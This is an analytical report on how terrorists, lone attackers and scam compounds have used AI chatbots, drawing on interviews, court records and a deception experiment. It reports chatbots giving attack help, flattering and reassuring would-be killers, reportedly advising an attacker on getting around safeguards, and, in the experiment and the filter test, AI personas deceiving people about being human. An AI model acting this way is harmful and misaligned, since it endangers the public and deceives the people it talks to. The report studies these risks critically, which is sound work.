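Nigerian soldiers dig trenches around their bases and towns to stop attackers from riding in. According to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, former Boko Haram commanders told Juelich that one of these trenches had stopped an assault on a base, and that the group then consulted AI.

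"We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former ISWAP member said, adding that the group used AI to learn how to do it. *The handler was the app*, dexteringram's blog post about the study, reports that mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches, filled them with broken glass and fire, and kept jumping until they could clear them. It says they then took the base. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 people died in the training and eight made the jump.

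The group had already decided to try the stunt after seeing a film, and the chatbot gave them instructions before they practised it. Those instructions could have saved the mechanics and riders much time, or persuaded commanders that the stunt was possible. But people have jumped motorcycles over obstacles for decades, and a mechanic with a few motorcycles and riders willing to risk crashing might have worked out how to do it without the chatbot. The interviews cannot show how long that would have taken.

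The deaths are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the 18 dead and the eight who succeeded were everyone who tried, about 69 per cent of the riders died. The advice could have caused some of those deaths or prevented further ones. To find out, an investigator would need the saved conversation and the mechanics' account of which instructions they followed.

The episode shows how much the group was willing to lose for one tactic. If the figures are right, a model of misuse that assumes people give up after a few failures would be badly wrong about Boko Haram. Better safeguards probably would not have prevented the jumps, since advice on motorcycle stunts has many innocent uses.

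### The smaller attacking units

A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men into an attack because it had that many, and that 60 of them died. He said the group learned "with the help of AI" that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. He also said members learned more about coordinating attacks.

Here the chatbot may have supplied the idea, or at least the argument for it. A commander who had always relied on large numbers of fighters could have described a failed attack and received a list of reasons to use fewer. If AI units really did review operations this way, they gave the factions access at any time to the kind of advice a staff officer provides.

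But losing 60 fighters is a strong reason to change tactics, even without a chatbot's advice. ISWAP was also receiving tactical guidance from Islamic State, and the Cipher Brief counts surveillance drones among ISWAP's most effective means of detecting Nigerian troop movements and setting ambushes. A small unit that knows where the soldiers are can attempt operations that previously required a large one. Human spies could have had the same effect. The Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes ISWAP members who live as farmers, traders or artisans and gather information for the group, and says that espionage generally precedes the factions' offensives.

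Lower casualties would not show that the smaller units fought better, either. In the attack that the fighter described, 30 per cent of the men died. If the group had sent 20 men and lost the same share, six would have died instead of 60, even if tactics had not improved. To judge the tactics, one would need to know the share who died over many attacks, what those attacks achieved and how well the targets were defended. Juelich says that her interviewees' reports of reduced casualties are very hard to quantify.

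The motorcycle jumps are the stronger evidence that AI helped, because members asked a specific question, received instructions and acted on them. The move to smaller units may have mattered more on the battlefield, but more things besides AI could explain it, and the account of AI's role is vaguer.

### The dispute over what AI added

The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. The interviews are strong evidence that the group used AI and moderate evidence that AI helped, but they do not show whether it was necessary.

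According to a passage of the report quoted by ASIS International, parallel improvements, for example in recruitment, intelligence gathering and the purchase of drone parts, enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares several improvements with one, rather than a group that has AI with a group that lacks it, since a group could in principle make each of those improvements by other means.

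Boko Haram already had experienced fighters, foreign advisers, internet access and money, which is the main reason to doubt a more alarming reading of AI's effect. Bacon considers the change from AI largely incremental, perhaps improving some areas of some organisations' work by 5 or 10 per cent, or at most about 20 per cent. These figures are her impression, and nobody has measured them. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), terrorism researcher Graig Klein similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism.

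Juelich agrees that most of the gains so far are in efficiency, and that too many other things changed at once for anyone to clearly attribute a group's growing strength to AI. She is less reassured by this, because small gains can accumulate until a group solves a technical problem it could not solve before, as she believes happened with ISWAP's drones. Armed drones were new to ISWAP though not to warfare, so Klein's point that AI creates no new forms of terrorism is compatible with Juelich's claim that it gives particular groups new abilities. People who live near a Nigerian army base have more reason to care about Juelich's claim. But because so much else changed at the same time, it is still unclear whether AI was responsible for ISWAP's drones.

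AI companies told the New York Times that their safety measures had improved significantly since the period the study covers. This is a fair caution about applying the findings today, because the study did not test current safeguards. The companies' response does not contradict what the interviewees said about 2023 and 2024, which the companies could check against any records they still have.

Juelich answers that people can still get harmful help from the latest models, and that standards differ so much between companies that a user refused by one model can try another. Her December article cites a November 2026 investigation by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Her evidence about current models therefore comes from tests by people posing as terrorists, and her interviews support only her claims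 about the past. The models have also become far more capable since 2024, so an answer that gets past the safeguards today could be more useful to a group like ISWAP than anything its members described.

In September 2026, Al Jazeera again reported that fighters had used chatbots to help build more powerful bombs, plan attacks and solve problems. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026) reprints the article. According to a Greek summary, Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), the article combines testimony from former members with Al Jazeera's own material and also discusses the Cambridge research. The testimony would give Juelich's findings some independent support if it came from people she had not interviewed, especially if they had served in other units, but it would add very little if her own interviewees were repeating their stories to a journalist.

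### Attitudes to mass-casualty weapons

Some former members were open to the use of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, but the uses of AI they reported were conventional. The study does not describe the group using chatbots to build a chemical or biological weapon.

Juelich says in the podcast that, according to her interviewees, the group's leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons but considered them out of reach. The leaders disagreed more about whether to release such a weapon than about whether to acquire one. Most of the interviewees were mid-level commanders and specialists, so some of this may be second-hand, and discussing a weapon is far short of having a programme with materials and a laboratory. Juelich thinks chemical weapons are the more realistic danger at present.

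She explains the interest by arguing that a very powerful weapon gives a group leverage even if the group never uses it. If she is right, analysts who look only for apocalyptic groups that want to kill as many people as possible will underestimate how many groups have a reason to seek such a weapon. Her interviews offer some support for this, suggesting that leaders who objected to releasing a biological weapon did not necessarily object to having one.

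## What do court records show about attackers who used chatbots?

Former Boko Haram members told Juelich what they remembered asking chatbots and what the chatbots answered. After an attack by someone acting alone, police can often read the conversation itself, on a seized phone or in the AI company's records. Parts of such conversations have become public after attacks in Britain, the United States and Canada. They are good evidence of what the attackers wanted to know, and sometimes of how a chatbot responded. It is much harder to tell whether an attack would have gone differently without the chatbot.

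### What each document can prove

An American criminal case often begins with a complaint and an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an investigator sets out enough evidence to justify an arrest and which the defence has not yet answered. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with chemicals, and the affidavit cites records of Bartkus's use of an AI chat application. The Justice Department's press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, notes that a complaint contains only allegations. Park died in custody that June, so the allegations against him will not be tested at trial.

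Prosecutors can use a chatbot conversation itself as a trial exhibit, but they have to show that it is authentic and that the defendant typed it. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* reports that the exhibit list in his case includes more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations. Prosecutors draw up such lists before a trial, so an item's inclusion doesn't mean a jury has seen or believed it.

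Judgments carry more weight because the judge has heard both sides, but only on the questions the court had to answer. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty, so the main dispute was how far mental illness reduced his responsibility. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) draws on six days of psychiatric evidence and includes detailed findings about when Chail formed his plan. The judge did not have to decide, and did not decide, whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot he had been talking to.

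Police can release information much sooner than courts, but they may know less. Matthew Livelsberger exploded a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. Less than a week later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT. They were still examining his laptop, phone and watch, according to Fortune (2025). A coroner's main task is to establish who died and how, so a coroner may address the attacker's chatbot conversations only in passing.

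A civil complaint gives the plaintiffs' version of events. If the defendant asks for dismissal, an American judge generally assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a lawsuit can survive that stage before anyone has proved anything. Civil suits matter here because they can force AI companies to hand over records, and because Livelsberger, Bartkus and the Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada all died in their attacks and will never stand trial.

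### Why a chat log is better than memory

A chat log preserves the exact words on both sides and the time of each message. Chail also kept a journal, but it was less reliable. He wrote that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and the court accepted that he might have rewritten entries to suit a particular story. Four months after his arrest, he told doctors that he had made everything sound "bigger than it was".

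The dated records are firmer evidence. They show that Chail searched the web for "Sandringham Christmas" in September 2021, bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December. Hilliard also accepted Chail's later account that he had formed the plan early in 2021. The chatbot therefore cannot have given him the idea or led him to buy the weapon.

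It is easier to rule out a chatbot's influence from chat logs than to prove it. If someone asks a chatbot a question in the morning and buys equipment in the afternoon, the answer may have helped him, or he may have been going to buy it anyway. The log also doesn't show what he would have found with a search engine. It records what he typed into one app, so investigators need other evidence to tell whether he read the reply, believed it and acted on it.

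The public also usually sees only extracts from the conversations. The sentencing remarks include Chail's message of 17 December saying he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, but leave out the chatbot's reply, "that's very wise", which RTÉ reported from the prosecution's account in court. Someone who read only the remarks would underestimate how warmly the chatbot responded.

### Five attacks compared

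| Attack | What the attacker asked or discussed | How the chatbot responded | Other sources and preparation | What officials said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | His plan, his worth, whether to act early | Affection and reassurance, but also that his purpose was to live | A plan months older than the chats, web searches, online purchases | The judge found that the plan came first |
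| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition, fireworks, anonymous purchases | Public information with warnings, according to OpenAI | A career in the US Army's special forces | The sheriff called it a "game changer" |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Distress, firearms, reactions to shootings and, according to a lawsuit, busy times on campus | Consolation, and what OpenAI calls factual information | First-hand knowledge of the campus | Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI |
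| Palm Springs, May 2025 | How to make explosives | Not described in the prosecutors' press release | An alleged accomplice, chemicals, experiments | Prosecutors cited the chats but built the charge on the chemicals |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Scenes of gun violence and, according to press reports, weapon parts | Over 1,800 refusals, according to OpenAI; praise and practical advice, according to press reports | Possibly other AI tools | The police investigation was still open in December 2026 |

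Livelsberger's questions were the most practical. He asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. He sent more than 17 such prompts within an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, and the ones police showed were in plain English, with no sign of a jailbreak. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

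OpenAI said in a statement carried by Scripps News that ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet, along with warnings. That does not contradict the sheriff, because getting public information faster and in one place is still useful. But Livelsberger was a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and he probably knew more about explosives than almost any volunteer in an uplift study. ChatGPT may have saved him a few hours of searching, but nothing police released suggests he would have given up without it.

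In the Palm Springs case, Bartkus had even more sources of help besides the chatbot. He researched explosives with it three days before Park came to stay for two weeks. The affidavit alleges that the two men ran "experiments" in a garage during that stay. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), citing the complaint, reports that Park had been buying the main chemical since October 2022. An FBI official also mentioned a recipe resembling that of the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. Bartkus therefore had materials, a partner and almost four months between the chat and the attack. The two men might have started from the chatbot's answers, or Bartkus might have learned from them only what Park was about to tell him. Investigators could partly settle this by comparing the answers with what the men tried in the garage and with the bomb.

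Ikner's records are far larger. News4JAX (2026) reported in April 2026 that he had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, and that his trial had been postponed to October. On the morning of the shooting he wrote about suicide, then asked about firearms and about how the media cover mass shootings. A federal lawsuit described by PBS alleges that he also asked about the busiest times at the student union. As a student at the university, he could have seen for himself when the building was crowded, so this answer would have added little to what he knew. Answers about firearms could have mattered more if he had little experience with guns.

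Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, in reply to three lawsuits over the shooting, argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took the opposite view when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

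Uthmeier's remark is an accusation, and even a conviction would not establish what would have happened without ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors were examining whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the crime. A person who drives a robber to a bank can be guilty of aiding the robbery even if the robber would otherwise have taken the bus. But an estimate of AI's effect on risk depends mainly on whether the attacker had such alternatives.

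### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account eight months earlier. The company considered telling the police but decided that her activity did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious harm, according to Global News. She then opened a second account.

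Courthouse News reports that plaintiffs claim about a dozen employees did see an imminent risk and suggested contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders turned them down. Plaintiffs in thirty more lawsuits, filed in September, also allege that officials in charge of public relations overrode the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

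A verdict on OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police would be weak evidence of uplift, because what would have happened after a warning is a separate question from what would have happened if Van Rootselaar had never used a chatbot. The plaintiffs could be right that a warning would have saved lives even if ChatGPT taught her nothing, because her messages would still have alerted people who could intervene. It is also possible that a warning would have changed nothing even though ChatGPT had helped her a great deal.

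The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT contributed directly. The complaints filed in April allege that one model, GPT-4o, played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, one of which relied on several unnamed sources. The articles reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute", and later suggested how to make it work better.

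OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's count of over 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that the attacker seek professional help. The refusal count is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests ChatGPT should have refused. With 1,800 refusals, ChatGPT would have been strict if she made 1,900 such requests, but lax if she made 10,000. A few useful answers about a weapon could also matter more than all the refusals.

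The figures are better evidence of Van Rootselaar's persistence. She kept asking after hundreds of refusals and came back after a ban, whereas developers may assume when estimating risk that most novices give up. Her single case shows only that such persistence occurs.

The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the attacker complained about the new version and wrote that she would use other AI tools. She then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent, according to a Chinese report on OpenAI's filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If that is right, the safeguards may have driven her away from ChatGPT, but possibly to a competitor whose logs are not part of the case.

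On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release five days later, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives. The exception is sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot read the exchanges that bear most directly on technical help. OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in Canada because much of the evidence about causation is there. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) lists police officers, mental-health providers and school officials among the witnesses. OpenAI has an interest in moving the lawsuits, but it is right that the chat logs alone cannot explain the attack.

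### Encouragement and companionship

Technical help affects what a person can do, but a chatbot can also encourage him, which affects whether he wants to do it and whether he continues when he has doubts. The Windsor case is the best documented example of this encouragement, and it involved almost no technical help.

Chail, who was 19 and isolated, named his Replika companion Sarai. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. He later told a psychiatrist that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive.

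The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis but largely agreed about the chatbot. Dr Brown, who treated him in hospital, believed he had been psychotic and particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given him. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think he was psychotic but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Their agreement makes some influence plausible, but neither could say how large it was. Chail also described hearing encouragement from imaginary figures he had known since childhood.

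The same chatbot may have helped to stop him. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and walked up to an armed officer. He had an obvious reason to say that he changed his mind, but the log shows that the chatbot had written something like this two weeks earlier, and Hilliard accepted that the memory led him to abandon the plan. The conversations may therefore have strengthened his resolve for three weeks and then weakened it once he was in the castle grounds, so their net effect is unknown.

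In the two later shootings, the chatbots' emotional responses were mixed as well. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports from the transcripts that Ikner asked ChatGPT what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and that it tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. ChatGPT may have both referred Van Rootselaar to professional help 500 times and complimented her ammunition device, as it reportedly did. The effect would depend on which response she took seriously.

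Uplift studies rarely measure any of this, because the researchers give volunteers their goal. A chatbot that made a lonely person more determined but taught him nothing would score zero. Researchers cannot encourage volunteers to plan a murder, but they could test whether an agreeable chatbot makes people stick to a bad but harmless decision. Court records and psychiatric interviews are almost the only evidence on whether chatbots make people more determined to commit violence.

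### Counting attacks linked to AI

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, tracks cases involving AI. It has counted over 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and over 70 linked deaths. Because the cases involve so many tools, stricter rules at one company would probably address only part of the problem. A death counts as linked if it happened in an attack that involved AI, so the attacker might have killed the same people without it.

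Totals like these also depend heavily on which cases are included. The five attacks compared here killed ten victims, eight of them at Tumbler Ridge, and the death toll is 13 if the three attackers who died are included. Terrorism researchers Broekaert and Webber reviewed plots from 2025. Counting only that year would leave out Windsor and Tumbler Ridge and reduce the number of victims from ten to two. A strict definition of terrorism could also exclude school and campus shootings without a political motive, while counting plots rather than attacks would add cases in which nobody was hurt. The total also depends on whether the attacker must have used AI to prepare or only have talked to it.

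Lawsuits are an even worse measure of how often attacks occur. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). But 30 of them had just come from Tumbler Ridge.

The biggest gap in all these counts is that they don't show how many people like the attackers use chatbots. Suppose that 100 people carry out attacks in a year and that half of all people like them use chatbots. Investigators would find chatbot histories in about 50 cases even if chatbots had no effect. If the share of users then rose to 80 per cent, they would find about 80, which would look like a rise in AI-assisted violence although the number of attacks had not changed. The gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety argues that chatbots are making mass shootings worse and cites the Florida case (WFLA Orlando,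 *AI Report*, 2026). It may be right, but a list of shooters who used chatbots cannot establish that chatbots made the shootings worse.

Hindsight creates a similar problem within each case, because anyone who reads Ikner's 13,000 messages after the shooting knows which ones to look for. A question about how the country would react to a campus shooting could have come from a worried student or a journalist, and nobody has published how many users ask such things and never hurt anyone. Suicidal messages followed within hours by questions about firearms are a more specific warning. Even so, judging whether a company should have acted on them requires knowing how many innocent people it would have reported to the police by treating similar conversations the same way.

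Other errors make the counts too low. Hilliard sentenced Chail 21 months after his arrest, and journalists obtained Ikner's transcripts about a year after the Florida shooting. Police may not search for AI use when they already have enough evidence to convict, and an attacker may have deleted his chats. These delays and omissions may partly explain why so few cases are known. Jonathan Hall, who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, suggested in 2025 that the small number might mean the problem was overblown.

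Hall's inference was reasonable, because if chatbots had turned large numbers of would-be terrorists into capable ones, some would probably have reached the courts by then. But a low count in 2025 mostly reflected attacks planned with models from 2024 or earlier, and it could not rule out a small effect or one just beginning. Later cases weaken his suggestion but don't refute it, because chatbot use has also become more common among people who never commit a crime. Police could make future counts far more informative by recording whether each attacker used AI, including when they checked and found no sign of it.

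## What do people from inside scam compounds report?

Many people in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where gangs run online fraud, use chatbots because a boss orders them to, unlike the attackers in the court cases, who chose to use them. Up to 300,000 people work in the compounds across Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), and many were lured by fake advertisements for well-paid jobs. The person typing a request may therefore be a trafficking victim acting on someone else's intent to defraud.

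Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues asked people from the compounds how they used AI, then tested whether a chatbot could do part of the work by itself. They report the results in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

The study is about romance-baiting, which many people call "pig butchering". A scammer sends many messages that seem meant for someone else, and keeps talking to those who reply, have money and seem lonely. Over weeks or months, the scammer builds a friendship or romance with the victim while claiming to make money from cryptocurrency. The victim then invests through a fake trading platform, sees false profits and may withdraw a small sum. After that, the victim pays larger sums and invented fees until the money runs out or they give up.

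### Interviews with 145 insiders

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher positions or provided services, and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. They interviewed only people they could confirm were physically safe and mentally stable, which probably excluded most of those still held in a compound.

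The researchers did not record the interviews, for safety reasons. They took notes, sometimes through an interpreter. Two of them coded a shared subset with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but both worked from the notes, so they could have repeated a note-taker's misunderstanding of an answer.

Trafficking survivors may prefer to say that ChatGPT wrote the messages that ruined someone. Managers and AI specialists have different motives, so a claim is more credible if they and survivors both make it than if only survivors do.

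The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans drawn by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 260 people, or 87 per cent of the division, found victims and built up their trust. The other 13 per cent ran the operation and took the money. The paper's summary applies the 87 per cent figure to scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. Dividing the work among staff does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic hand-over between workers.

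### What 34 out of 34 can show

From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations.

If the researchers had drawn those 34 people at random from all scam workers, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that more than about 92 per cent of scam workers used ChatGPT. If a share p of workers used it, the chance that all 34 would report using it is p³⁴. That chance is 0.05 when p = 0.05^(1/34), or about 0.916, and smaller for any lower share.

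The researchers did not choose the 34 at random, so that bound does not follow. Some of the 34 may have been colleagues with the same manager and the same tools. If they came from only five offices, and each office either made everyone use ChatGPT or did not use it at all, the researchers would have five independent observations instead of 34. The same calculation would then give a bound of 0.05^(1/5), or about 55 per cent, and even that assumes the offices were chosen at random.

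Still, all 34 insiders would be unlikely to report ChatGPT use if it were rare in the industry. They described pasting in rough drafts and asking for a certain style, such as that of an upper-class professional, and translating messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French. They also described pasting in a victim's messages and asking for a reply. Thirty of the 34 mentioned using a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT.

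Account records support this description. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and reports that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. The scammers were mainly fitting AI into schemes they already ran. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that translated messages, invented personas, and kept records of workers' debts and fines, which matches what survivors say about debt bondage.

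Some scam workers also use AI that is built into their work software. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, combined interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines with an analysis of their software's source code. One program translates over 100 languages using large language models and includes a role-playing chatbot built on GPT-4. Another lets bosses watch workers' screens and generates reports on their behaviour, using more than 20 American, French and Chinese models. Gressel's insiders had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance, but since this program uses them, that rule may not extend to every compound or every kind of software. Workers may not know which company's model does the translating, so source code is better evidence of this than interviews.

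AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) profiles Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models, and his smuggled records show some 50,000 targets in a month. That is almost 1,700 a day, far too many for real conversations, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message, which ordinary bulk-messaging software can send. The records are strong evidence of how many people one worker could reach, but they don't show how much of that reach depended on AI.

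### Why the gangs kept human workers

Nobody told Gressel and colleagues of a scam that ran without people from the first message to the theft. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an automated system. An automated system needs paid access to a model through an API, which lets software send requests directly, while a worker who copies messages into a chatbot by hand can use a free account.

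The cost explanation is plausible even though chatbots are cheap, because a captive may cost a gang very little and can even bring in money. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar, and another worker was billed for "breathing seaside air". But gangs also pay for food, dormitories, guards, local protection and acquiring the worker. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for the cost of captives or chatbots. An AI specialist or a manager might know which costs less, but a trafficked worker is unlikely to have seen the accounts. The cost claim is therefore much less secure than the finding that workers used ChatGPT.

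AI could also make forced labour more useful to the gangs. The fake job advertisements that The Straits Times describes are aimed at educated English speakers, but one of Gressel's insiders said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English." If workers no longer need to speak the scam victims' language, traffickers can take people from a much larger pool. Nobody has shown that this caused the recent rise in trafficking, but it is a reason to doubt that better chatbots will soon replace the workers in the compounds.

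Gressel and colleagues expected police pressure to push the gangs towards automation, because software doesn't need dormitories that police can raid. Cambodia's year-long crackdown, which began in July 2025, is an early test of that prediction. In *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, Le (2026) found that bosses had moved to hotels, apartments and other countries and were still hiring. A Vietnamese investigator told her that someone could start a 15-person operation for less than $4,000. So far, the crackdown seems to have moved workers more than it has led gangs to replace them with software, although Le did not study how much AI the new offices use.

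Her reporting also suggests that the cost argument could weaken, because more recruits now apply voluntarily and expect wages. One advertisement offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a job in Pakistan that appeared to involve video calls with romance-scam victims. A gang that pays its workers has more to gain from automating their work, at least the text messages, than one that holds them captive.

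Scammers have already automated some of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them. On the messaging app Telegram, the gang mixed automated messages with human operators, and a "mentor" who used ChatGPT then pressed the men for payments. OpenAI considered this mix of automation and human operators unusual, and could not verify how much money the gang made.

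In that case people still extracted the money, as they did in the compounds that Gressel's team studied. Insiders said that gangs give this stage to their most skilled staff because a mistake can waste weeks of work. Cheaper models would not remove that risk, and to automate this stage the gangs would have to trust a model with their most valuable victims.

### The seven-day experiment

To test whether a chatbot could build trust on its own, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 32 entered the main study. Ten of those 32 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis.

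Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but university staff with six hours of training played one and an AI agent played the other. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. The agent used mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o summarising the previous days' messages. Other software made it pause, mistype and get in touch after a silence, as a person might. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

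The volunteers trusted the AI partner more. The gap in overall trust scores had a p-value of 0.007, so a gap at least this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time if people trusted both kinds of partner equally. The AI partner scored clearly higher on emotional trust and sense of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. One volunteer called the agent's company "almost addictive".

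The volunteers were also more likely to do what the AI asked. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) installed its app, against 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human partner. The researchers call this difference significant but report no test of it. Because every volunteer received both requests, the result depends on how many people complied with only one partner, which the published percentages don't show. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that lopsided about 18 per cent of the time.

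The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own story. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app. The AI partner had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so agreeing to try it could feel like a favour. Some of the gap may come from the app or the story. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have shown whether it did.

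The university staff were also weak substitutes for scammers. They chatted as part of their regular work, without months of practice or a supervisor carrying an electric baton. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better, which would narrow the gap. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner, perhaps because it was more attentive. Software would have that advantage over real scammers too, and it might be larger, because a scammer juggling dozens of victims may be even more distracted than a university employee. The experiment cannot show which of these differences would have the larger effect.

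The study's interviews point to a more basic problem. If every insider already used ChatGPT, an automated scammer would realistically be replacing workers who use ChatGPT, but the experiment compared the agent with people who followed a playbook. The 28-point gap therefore does not estimate how much a gang would gain by replacing its present workers.

Ten of the 32 volunteers withdrew, a large share, which the researchers put down to lack of time or interest. Each remaining volunteer judged both partners, so the withdrawals bias the comparison towards the AI only if people left because of how they felt about one partner in particular. However, the withdrawals could easily inflate the compliance rates. If all ten would have ignored both requests, the rates among the 32 would have been about 31 and 13 per cent.

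Installing a legitimate app is also a very small request. The volunteers knew they were in a university study, and the AI partner mentioned on the last day that the study was about to end. Someone who would try an app under those conditions might never send money to a stranger. On the other hand, a real scammer has months to work on a victim and can look for unusually lonely people, while these volunteers were probably better than most at spotting online deception. They were also told to keep talking, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would answer the first message.

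When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and some volunteers had voiced suspicions during the week but then dropped them. The result also suggests that people could have noticed the signs if they had thought to look. Warning people that online friends may be chatbots could therefore help, at least against an agent like this one. Today's models are much more capable and may leave fewer signs.

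### Why the filters found nothing

The researchers then tested the safeguards by asking three models, each playing the part, whether they were AI. They put five plain questions to each model, 20 times per question, and no model said it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

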